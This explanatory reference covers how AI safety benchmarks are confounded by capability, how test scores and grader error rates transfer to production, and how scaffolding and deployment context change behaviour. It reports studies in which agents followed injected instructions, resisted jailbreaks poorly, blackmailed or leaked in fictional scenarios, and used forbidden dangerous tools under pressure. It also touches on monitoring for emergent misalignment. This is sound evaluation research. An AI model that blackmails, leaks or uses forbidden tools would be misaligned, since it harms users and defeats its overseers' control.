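1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
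2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They calculated the *rank correlation* between the capability score and each safety benchmark. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

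Some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
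| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks were no more distinct from capability than the capability benchmarks were from each other. A developer could expect almost any upgrade to improve a model's ETHICS score.

Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlated with capability while scores on tests of behaviour did not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation each time. They also found that the Brier score, which grades a model's stated confidence, may work for comparing ways to improve a single model's confidence estimates but can mislead when used to compare different language models. Across those models, it correlated with plain accuracy at 0.96.

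### Removing capability from the comparison

A high correlation with capability is a reason to doubt a benchmark, but it doesn't show what the benchmark measures beyond capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out for four tests of AI agents by running them on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025.

R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a recorded agent session was unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few for a useful comparison.

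Wang and colleagues measured capability as the average of two standardised scores, one from 500 questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and one from 198 graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond. They then asked whether each safety score was related to three separate outcomes after adjusting for capability. The method is a *partial correlation* on ranks:

1. Rank the models by safety score, by outcome and by capability.
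2. Fit a straight line that predicts the safety rank from the capability rank. Each model's *residual* is the distance between its actual and predicted rank.
3. Do the same for the outcome.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Here is an invented example with five models, where 5 is the best rank:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Outcome rank | Safety residual | Outcome residual |
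|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The safety score and the outcome correlate at 0.7, but at only 0.3 after both are adjusted for capability. Model E ranks high on both, but slightly lower than its capability predicts.

The real results were:

| | Success at retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
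|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The blackmail test uses fictional scenarios, and *jailbreaks* are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

No single capability correction could work for every outcome, as the first row shows. More capable models completed more tasks but were also more likely to blackmail or leak information. Across the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by about 1.0 (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48).

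Among the adjusted results, only the link between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is clearly different from zero. Its interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, when Wang and colleagues resample whole developers. Both tests also score compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree, and the result is weak evidence about other kinds of safety. The remaining results are inconclusive because, with 18 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

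The correlation also depends on how R-Judge is scored. The R-Judge row uses the share of harmless sessions that the model correctly calls harmless. Giving equal weight to accuracy on unsafe sessions lowers the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks from +0.37 to +0.04 on the same 20 models. R-Judge's official score has a worse problem, because a program that called every session unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

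### Patterns that change with the panel

Wang and colleagues at first thought they had found a trade-off. In their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless sessions on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

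A later analysis extended two of the outcomes to a panel of 41 models. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 (one model had no usable result), and the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose from +0.08 to +0.34. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the data do not establish that newer models follow a different pattern. But adding the 19 models would have shrunk a capability correction for blackmail and leaks based on the first panel by almost two-thirds.

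### Measuring inclination apart from ability

Adjusting for capability is less necessary if the test result depends little on it. *PropensityBench* gives an agent two tools and tells it that both will complete its task, but that one is forbidden and dangerous. The safe tool always returns an error, and a series of messages then puts the agent under growing pressure to finish. The dangerous tool needs no input, so even a weak model can use it.

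Across 12 models, the share of scenarios in which a model used the dangerous tool correlated at about 0.10 with its LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes between two anonymous answers. This is weak support for the paper's claim that the two are largely decoupled, because with so few models the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.50 to +0.64. The direction of the correlation is also unclear, because a chart caption relates the rating to harmful choices while the text relates it to safe ones.

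In a test of inclination, the same update can also raise the harm rate under one condition and lower it under another. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the dangerous tool in 3.7% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 36.5%. Under full pressure, the rate fell from 77.8% to 68.0%. The overall capability gain was the same in both comparisons, so a correction based on capability alone could not explain both changes.

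Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model capability and propensity together. More capability always helps with a task, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, both a reckless and an overcautious model will choose badly between a safe payment and a gamble. They write the chance of success as

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

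Here $\theta$ is the model's propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ sets how sharply success falls off outside the range, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes a standard model of capability.

To see how much propensities add to prediction, they built predictors of which questions each of 12 models would answer correctly. One version used ratings of the abilities each question demands, and the other also used ratings of the propensities that suit it. They scored the predictors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks the predictors had not seen, the propensity ratings raised the score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On familiar benchmarks the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be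 chance.

The gain is small, and it concerns success at ordinary tasks, not harm. But the method estimates a propensity from a model's own answers, without reference to other models, so an analyst could track a model over time by placing two versions of it on the same scale.

### Two generations on the same prompts

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* compares successive models directly. In both of its phases, the researchers used the same 726 prompts, which 26 specialists had written to provoke harmful answers. Half combined text with an image. The changes mentioned at the start of this reference were percentage points, and the underlying success rates were:

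| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% and 27% | 9% and 27% | 30% and 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% and 19% | 5% and 19% | 12% and 20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Large | 62% and 55% | 61% and 50% | 63% and 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Omni | 39% and 34% | 47% and 35% | 31% and 33% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and those rates do not fit the changes the paper reports.

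The raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, and a refusal counted as a 1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused substantially less often than their predecessors, which complicates the ratings. Suppose an old model refuses 70 of 100 prompts and gives harmful answers to 10 of the other 30. Its successor refuses 40 and gives harmful answers to 20 of the other 60. The harm rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but when the models do answer, a third of the answers are harmful in both cases.

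The increase in harm is real in this example, but it could result from a deliberate change. Developers sometimes train models to refuse less because earlier versions refused too many innocent requests. The lowest rating also covers harmless, helpful answers and failed attempts at harmful answers, so two models with the same average rating may behave very differently. The study recorded refusals but did not analyse them as a separate outcome. The newer Qwen model refused more often than the older one, which might explain all of its improvement.

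The raters also changed, from 17 people in the first phase to 12 in the second. In the study's regression, the standard error for comparing a model with GPT-4o is about 0.06 within the first phase and 0.24 across phases. Differences in how strictly two separate panels of these sizes rate responses would increase the standard error by about that much. A stricter second panel can't explain the whole GPT result, because the rate for text-only prompts fell slightly while the rate for prompts with images tripled.

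GPT-5 may understand images better and so be able to act on more of the harmful requests they contain. But Pixtral Large is presumably more capable than Pixtral 12B, and its rate for prompts with images went down.

### Why adjusting for capability can fail

The capability score may not measure the skills that affect the harm rate. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, but an agent also has to use tools and carry out plans. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an unskilled agent can look well behaved. Adjusting for exam knowledge removes this effect only if knowledge and skill with tools are correlated across models.

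InjecAgent has a similar problem with invalid outputs, which were more common among the less capable models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid output in only 116 of 300 tests. It resisted 12% of attacks if all invalid outputs count as successful attacks, and 74% if they all count as safe.

Even a score that measures the right skill contains error, and the adjustment then leaves some capability in the residuals. Suppose a safety score and an outcome each correlate with true capability at $r$ and have no other connection. If the measured capability score correlates with true capability at $k$, the partial correlation is

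$$\frac{r^2(1-k^2)}{1-r^2k^2}$$

It should be zero, and it is if $k = 1$. But with $r = 0.8$, it is 0.25 for $k = 0.9$ and 0.39 for $k = 0.8$. These values of $k$ are realistic. If the average correlation of 0.675 between Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks reflects one shared ability, $k$ is about 0.82 for a single benchmark and about 0.90 for an average of two. An analyst could therefore find a moderate "safety" relationship that comes only from capability differences the adjustment didn't remove.

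Developers also differ in their training data, safety methods and much else, and some of these differences go along with capability. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and safety separately for the six developers with at least four models in the larger panel:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
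| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

Each figure is very uncertain. With four models, a perfect positive or negative correlation would occur by chance one time in 12. But the overall correlation of −0.16 for blackmail and leaks doesn't describe any of these developers well.

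Finally, safety training can change the capability score. Ren and colleagues treated both GPQA and Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, as safety benchmarks, but the two later studies used them to measure capability. Training a model on people's preferences may both make it safer and raise its Arena rating, and training it to refuse chemistry questions might lower its GPQA score.

Suppose safety training cuts harm by 30% and also lowers the capability score. If a capability drop of that size usually goes with 10% less harm across models, the adjustment attributes that 10% to capability and only a 22% cut to the training (0.7/0.9 is about 0.78). In the four-term equation for a changing rate, the whole 30% counts as an effect of the intervention.

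### Correcting one model's change over time

A company can't yet use a correlation across models to work out how much of the change in its own model's harm rate came from capability. It would need a slope (the change in harm rate for a given change in capability) that holds for its own updates.

Suppose the company whose rate fell from 40 to 30 per 100,000 has a new version that is half a standard deviation more capable on the scale of the cross-model comparison. Suppose too that the logarithms of different models' harm rates have a standard deviation of 1. If capability correlates with harm at +0.16, as it does for blackmail and leaks in the larger panel, the extra capability should have multiplied harm by about 1.08, so safety training must have multiplied it by 0.69. With 40 models, sampling error gives that figure a range of about 0.59 to 0.81, which looks precise enough to use.

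But that range describes the *average* slope across models. If the company's own slope could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.7, a modest range given how much the developers differ, then the change in capability multiplied the harm rate by between 0.70 and 1.42. Safety training then multiplied it by between 0.53 and 1.06, so the training may have nearly halved the harm rate or slightly raised it.

Changes between real versions of a model can also depart from the average pattern across models. In Wang and colleagues' published scores for 18 models, GPQA and AgentHarm safety are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. From Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, the GPQA score rose only from 46.7% to 50.0%, but AgentHarm safety halved from 0.78 to 0.39. A correction based on the 18 models would attribute almost none of that fall to capability. It would be wrong if the newer model had become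 much better at using tools, which GPQA doesn't measure. Similarly, sycophancy was worse in the more capable models that Ren and colleagues tested, but Anthropic reports that it declined over successive generations of Claude.

Comparisons across models are more useful before an update, when a company is choosing a proxy to track. If a safety score rises with capability in nearly every panel of models, the company should expect it to rise after an upgrade even without new safety training, and should track something else. To estimate how much the score changes with capability, the company could vary one model's capability while keeping its safety training fixed, as Sun and Zhang did by changing GPT-6-Astra's reasoning effort.

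## Using one calibration in another deployment context

Suppose a company has measured everything carefully in its consumer chatbot. It knows how often its grader errs, it has learned which test scores go with which production rates, and it has used matched copies to measure what its safety training does. Then it puts the same model into a homework tutor. The tutor is a different *deployment context*, with its own users, tools, instructions and human oversight. Fresh labels are slow and expensive to collect, so the company would like to reuse its old numbers:

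- the grader's error rates, which convert a share of flagged conversations into a harm rate
- the conversion from a test score to a production rate
- the size of the training's effect, such as "halves the rate"

Any one of these can hold in the new context while the others fail. For example, a grader may score the tutor's conversations as accurately as the chatbot's, but the training may reduce harm much less with the tutor.

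### From a test score to a production rate

OpenAI has tried two conversions from test conversations to production rates and checked both against what later happened. One started from its tests of difficult prompts. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

$$\ln(\text{production rate}) = \alpha \ln(\text{test failure rate}) + \beta$$

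They then used GPT-5.4's test score to forecast its production rate. If $\alpha$ is 1, a model that fails the test twice as often also misbehaves twice as often in production. If $\alpha$ is 0, the test score carries no information about the production rate. Each line has two unknowns and is fitted to three models, so only one point is left to check the fit.

The forecasts below are approximate because they use the published, rounded rates and leave out the team's small-sample adjustment. Production rates are per 100,000 replies.

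| Category | Test failures of the three earlier models | Their production rates | $\alpha$ | GPT-5.4's test failures | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.4%, 6.6%, 3.9% | 69, 53, 89 | −1.0 | 6.7% | 54 | 110 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8%, 4.1%, 2.1% | 35, 20, 25 | −0.6 | 2.9% | 24 | 16 |
| Hate | 11.7%, 15.9%, 2.1% | 11, 38, 18 | 0.2 | 5.7% | 19 | 39 |
| Harassment | 24.1%, 29.4%, 19.0% | 32, 70, 56 | 0.4 | 21.0% | 48 | 63 |
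| Sexual content, minors | 0.9%, 8.7%, 0.9% | 2.4, 9.4, 7.2 | 0.4 | 3.4% | 6.7 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.1%, 7.2%, 4.7% | 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 4.4 | 3.7 |

For sexual content, the line has a negative slope because the earlier models that failed the test more often misbehaved less often in production. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, and its production rate rose, so the raw test score correctly indicated the direction of change. But the conversion predicted that the production rate would fall from 89 to 54.

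No line could match both production rates in the row on minors, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both failed 0.9% of the test, yet GPT-5.2's production rate was three times as high. Some of that difference may come from changes in traffic, which a fixed set of prompts can't capture.

The lines gave forecasts closer to the actual rate than repeating GPT-5.2's old rate in three of these six categories, and worse forecasts in the other three. They are also unreliable when a model fails none of the test prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing but still produced such content 11.4 times per 100,000 replies. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers add half a failure, which makes the forecast depend partly on how many prompts the test contains.

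There is modest evidence that OpenAI's replay of recent conversations forecasts these rates better than the lines do. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error in its line-based forecasts. The correction strengthened those forecasts and raised the p-value for the comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues therefore say that readers should not treat the final result as confirmatory.

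### Borrowing somebody else's conversations

OpenAI's other conversion used the replay method on public data. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations. They treated the share of bad replies as a direct forecast of the rate in ChatGPT.

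Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Both used the same models and graders, so the extra error comes from using older conversations by different people. If WildChat gave a rate of 40 per 100,000, an average-sized error would put the true rate at about 16 or 98. Such a forecast can distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but it is far too rough to detect a fall from 40 to 30.

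An error that affects two models equally cancels when they are compared, so WildChat might still show which is safer. An outsider who relied on it would have picked the better model 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing but still often wrong. Recent ChatGPT traffic gave the right direction in 20 of 27 comparisons (74%) and the difficult tests did so in 16 (59%), although those comparisons covered only disallowed content.

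Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for deception. Without it, the average error on deceptive behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its conversations came from people using ChatGPT. Nobody has yet published the same check for another company's models.

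### The grader's error rates

A company that moves a grader to another product can't reuse the share of flags that proved correct in the first one, because that share falls when harm is rarer. For the earlier grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the share was about 44%. In a product where only 0.01% of conversations are harmful, that grader flags about 0.108% of them, and multiplying this by 44% gives nearly five times the true harm rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer if the grader's error rates are the same in both products.

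A grader's error rates in one deployment context may well not be the same in another. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1 in 200 harmless pieces of fiction and 1 in 10,000 other harmless conversations. If fiction makes up 20% of one product's traffic and 1% of another's, the first product's false alarm rate is about seven times the second's, even though the grader is equally accurate on each kind of text in both products.

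Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how often a grader's calibration still holds in another context. Eight small language models each estimated the probability that an answer was correct, for 40 answers in each of eight fields, including mathematics, summarisation and programming. Such probabilities are often badly off, so the researchers adjusted them with a formula fitted to labelled answers. *Temperature scaling* fits one number, which pulls every probability towards or away from 50%. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, so it can also shift every probability up or down.

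Each judge's formula from one field could then go to the seven others, which makes 448 transfers. The table shows how often the adjusted probabilities were *worse* than the judge's original ones, measured by average squared error on answers that the researchers had held back:

| Source of the labels | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 answers from another field | 34% | 13% |
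| 16 answers from the target field | 12% | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% and 9%, but those results come from different formulas as well as different labels. With temperature scaling alone, 16 local labels reduced the failures only from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Local labels helped Platt scaling much more, probably because its extra parameter makes it more likely to fit patterns peculiar to the old field. A company that has to reuse old labels should therefore prefer temperature scaling, the simpler formula.

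Sixteen labels are much less useful when harms are rare. The judges gave many right and many wrong answers, so a small sample included both, but sixteen conversations drawn at random from a chatbot's traffic would almost never include a harmful one. The audit also covered correctness rather than harm, with only 24 test answers per transfer, so it supports collecting local labels but doesn't show how many a safety grader needs.

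Afrin and Shihab prove that the company can't check the grader in the new product without any labels unless it makes further assumptions. In their example, every output in the new context looks the same to the grader and gets the same score. A quarter of the outputs are correct in one possible world and three-quarters in another, but the company sees identical data in both. Any method must therefore give the same estimate of the share that is correct in both worlds, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

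The gap in answer accuracy between the two fields is a weak guide to whether to recalibrate. It correlated at 0.25 with the harm done by transferring a Platt formula, with a range that included zero, and at 0.09 when the experiment used another model's answers. Measuring the gap also takes labels from the new field, which the company could use to recalibrate instead.

Safety classifiers that work from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, may be even more fragile than graders that read the text directly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues found in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that shifting the embeddings by about one degree lowered these classifiers' score on a standard accuracy measure from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, so a company that monitored confidence could miss the failure. An update to the model that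 produces the embeddings could cause such a shift, and the classifier would then need retraining, or at least new labels.

### The size of the intervention's effect

Moving from a test to real traffic can also change how much an intervention does. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, studied filters that block harmful text before or after a chatbot answers. One of their comparisons removes the filter on users' messages and keeps only the filter on responses. They measured the result on 1,250 conversations written to include a lot of harm, and on a replay of 150,454 inputs from two days of a real product:

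| | Benchmark, both filters and response filter only | Change | Production, both filters and response filter only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns blocked | 52.1% and 9.6% | −82% | 0.149% and 0.114% | −23% |
| Turns blocked although the prompt was harmless | 5.2% and 2.1% | −60% | 0.118% and 0.093% | −21% |
| Harmful share of the responses shown | 2.00% and 2.65% | +33% | 0.0785% and 0.0798% | +1.7% |

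The absolute rates were bound to be lower in production, where most conversations are harmless, but the relative changes were smaller too. A company that expected removing the filter to raise harmful responses in production by 33%, as it did on the benchmark, would have overestimated the relative increase about twentyfold.

Hu and colleagues point out that every change went in the same direction in both settings. This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The directions in the first two rows were nearly certain in advance because removing a filter can hardly increase blocking. The third could have gone either way, but the rise measured in production amounts to about two extra harmful responses out of roughly 120. Privacy rules also kept people from reading the production conversations, so the harm labels there come from an automatic grader that nobody had checked on that traffic.

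### Reweighting to a new mix

An effect can differ between two contexts even when it is exactly the same for every kind of conversation. Suppose safety training halves the harm rate in personal conversations from 100 to 50 per 100,000, and leaves technical conversations at 10. The total effect then depends on the mix:

| | 20% personal | 60% personal |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 |
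| With the training | 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 |
| Reduction | 36% | 47% |

If the company measured a 36% cut in the first product and applied that figure to the second, it would forecast a rate of 41 instead of 34. In a coding assistant where 2% of conversations are personal, the same training would reduce harm by only 8%.

In general, let $m_k$ be the factor by which training multiplies the rate in conversations of type $k$, and let $h_k$ be that type's share of all *harm* before the training. The total rate is multiplied by

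$$\sum_k h_k m_k$$

In the first product, personal conversations are 20% of the traffic but account for 20 of the 28 harmful cases, or 71%. Halving the harm in those conversations removes 36% of the total. Real interventions can have equally uneven effects, as OpenAI's October 2025 update did across the categories of the company's difficult tests.

The company can therefore use the old data to estimate the effect in the new product if the effect *within* each conversation type is the same in both products and the old data include every type that occurs in the new one. It then needs only each type's share of conversations in the new product. Equivalently, it can weight each old conversation by its type's share in the new product divided by that type's share in the old one. Here a personal conversation gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a technical one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted rate with training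 is 3 × 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 34, as in the table.

This makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because it depends heavily on the small number of personal conversations. A sample of 100,000 conversations from the first product would be about as informative as 37,000 from the second.

Afrin and Shihab prove the same result for graders. If an output with given content is equally likely to be correct in both contexts, applying exact weights to the old data gives the right error for the new context. In an artificial test that met this condition, weighting cut the average squared error from 0.324 to 0.256. Weighting changed nothing between their real fields. A simple program could tell almost perfectly which field a question came from, so the old field had hardly any questions like those in the new one to give more weight to. A company moving from a chatbot to a coding agent could easily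 have the same problem.

It is harder to check whether training has the same effect on each type of conversation across products. "Personal conversations" may cover wedding speeches in one product and divorces in another. Narrower types reduce this problem, but each contains fewer harmful cases. If the company already has two products, it can measure the training's effect on each type in both. If the results agree, it is more reasonable to assume the same effect in a third.

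### Same weights, different behaviour

Even with identical conversations, a model may behave differently in a new product because of what the product adds to it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the *scaffolding* around it (the prompt, memory, search, interface and tools), and $C$ is the context, meaning the users, the task and the oversight. Measuring $M$ alone can't determine $B$ unless $S$ and $C$ stay fixed or make no difference.

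Their example is a medical assistant. One hospital passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the first answer. Another uses a model with the same weights but makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system may withhold a recommendation that the first gives immediately.

This argument shows that behaviour can differ, but it doesn't show by how much. The greater worry for attribution is that scaffolding may change the *effect* of an update. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four kinds of scaffolding in 180 conversations. A prompt to help users check the model's answers raised one model to the top score for that behaviour but made no measurable difference to another.

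Suppose these were an old and a new version of one model, and both scored 0 out of 2 without the prompt. With the prompt, the new version scores 2 and the old one scores 0. The version effect would be zero in a product without the prompt and as large as possible in a product with it. Reweighting conversations could not convert one result into the other, so the company would have to test both versions with the new scaffolding.

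Customers who reach a model through another company's servers have even less information. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reviewed the public documents of seven developers and six hosting companies. None let an outsider trace a published safety evaluation all the way to the system that answers users. The paper also reported that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on the access point. In further tests, behaviour varied between languages within one deployment and over 30 days of repeated questions. The researchers couldn't explain these differences because no public information linked the systems to a particular evaluated version.

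Names and version numbers are only a limited guide to which model is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered some kind of dated or numbered version, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that an answer came from the version in the safety report. A company can also change the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing between models without changing any model's weights.

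*the name is not the model*, a single-author paper, reports that the same harmful requests to one Gemini model succeeded several times as often through one access route as through another, under the same model name and in the same week. The test covered only that model and 100 requests, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

### When to collect new labels

Whether one calibration is enough depends on what has changed:

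| What differs in the new context | What the company can reuse | What it has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of familiar conversation types | Error rates and training effects within each type | Each type's share of the new traffic |
| A type of conversation that the old product lacked | Numbers for the other types | Harm, grader errors and the training's effect for the new type |
| The model version | Stored conversations and the grader's instructions | The grader's errors on some of the new model's outputs |
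| The system prompt, tools or hosting company | Stored conversations | The new system's outputs, with human labels for a sample |

The first row relies on harm and the training's effect being stable within each type, so it is still sensible to check a small labelled sample from the new product.

In research on monitoring models during training, one calibration transferred well in one respect and less well in another. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that measures a network's internal activity along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. The researchers calibrated it for each of four models on four training datasets, then used it on three new datasets. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

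But all those tests used a method that trains a small add-on to the network. When the researchers trained every weight instead, the main internal measure reached its maximum within ten steps and no longer showed how far the damage had progressed. They warn that a new architecture, training method, training length or starting model may require recalibration.

For updates within one product, *RADE* (2026) suggests running each new version on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. The company then calculates the share of requests whose *outcome* differs between versions $t$ and $t+1$:

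$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the new version answers 15 that the old version refused and refuses 15 that the old version answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, but $D$ is 3%, and those 30 requests are the ones to inspect first.

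The company should also run the old version twice, because a model that answers with some randomness will give different results from one run to the next. In the Gemini test, about a third of the decisions changed between two runs made three days apart through the same route, while the overall rate stayed the same. $D$ also misses any change within an outcome, such as an answer that becomes more dangerous, so labels are still needed when $D$ is low. A clean result also doesn't guarantee anything about the next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, also presented at ICML in 2026, argues from a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update.

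The company may need fewer labels to measure the effect of the training in the homework tutor than to estimate the tutor's harm rate. To estimate the rate, it has to know what share of harmful conversations the grader misses there, which takes many labels when harm is rare. It can estimate the relative effect without knowing that share, provided the grader misses the same share for both matched copies. Suppose the training halves the tutor's true rate from 100 to 50 per 100,000 conversations, and the grader catches only 60% of harmful conversations. If the company replays the tutor's conversations with both copies and people check every flag, they will confirm 60 cases per 100,000 without the training and 30 with it, which is still a reduction of one half. The assumption of equal misses would fail if the training made the remaining harmful answers harder to recognise.
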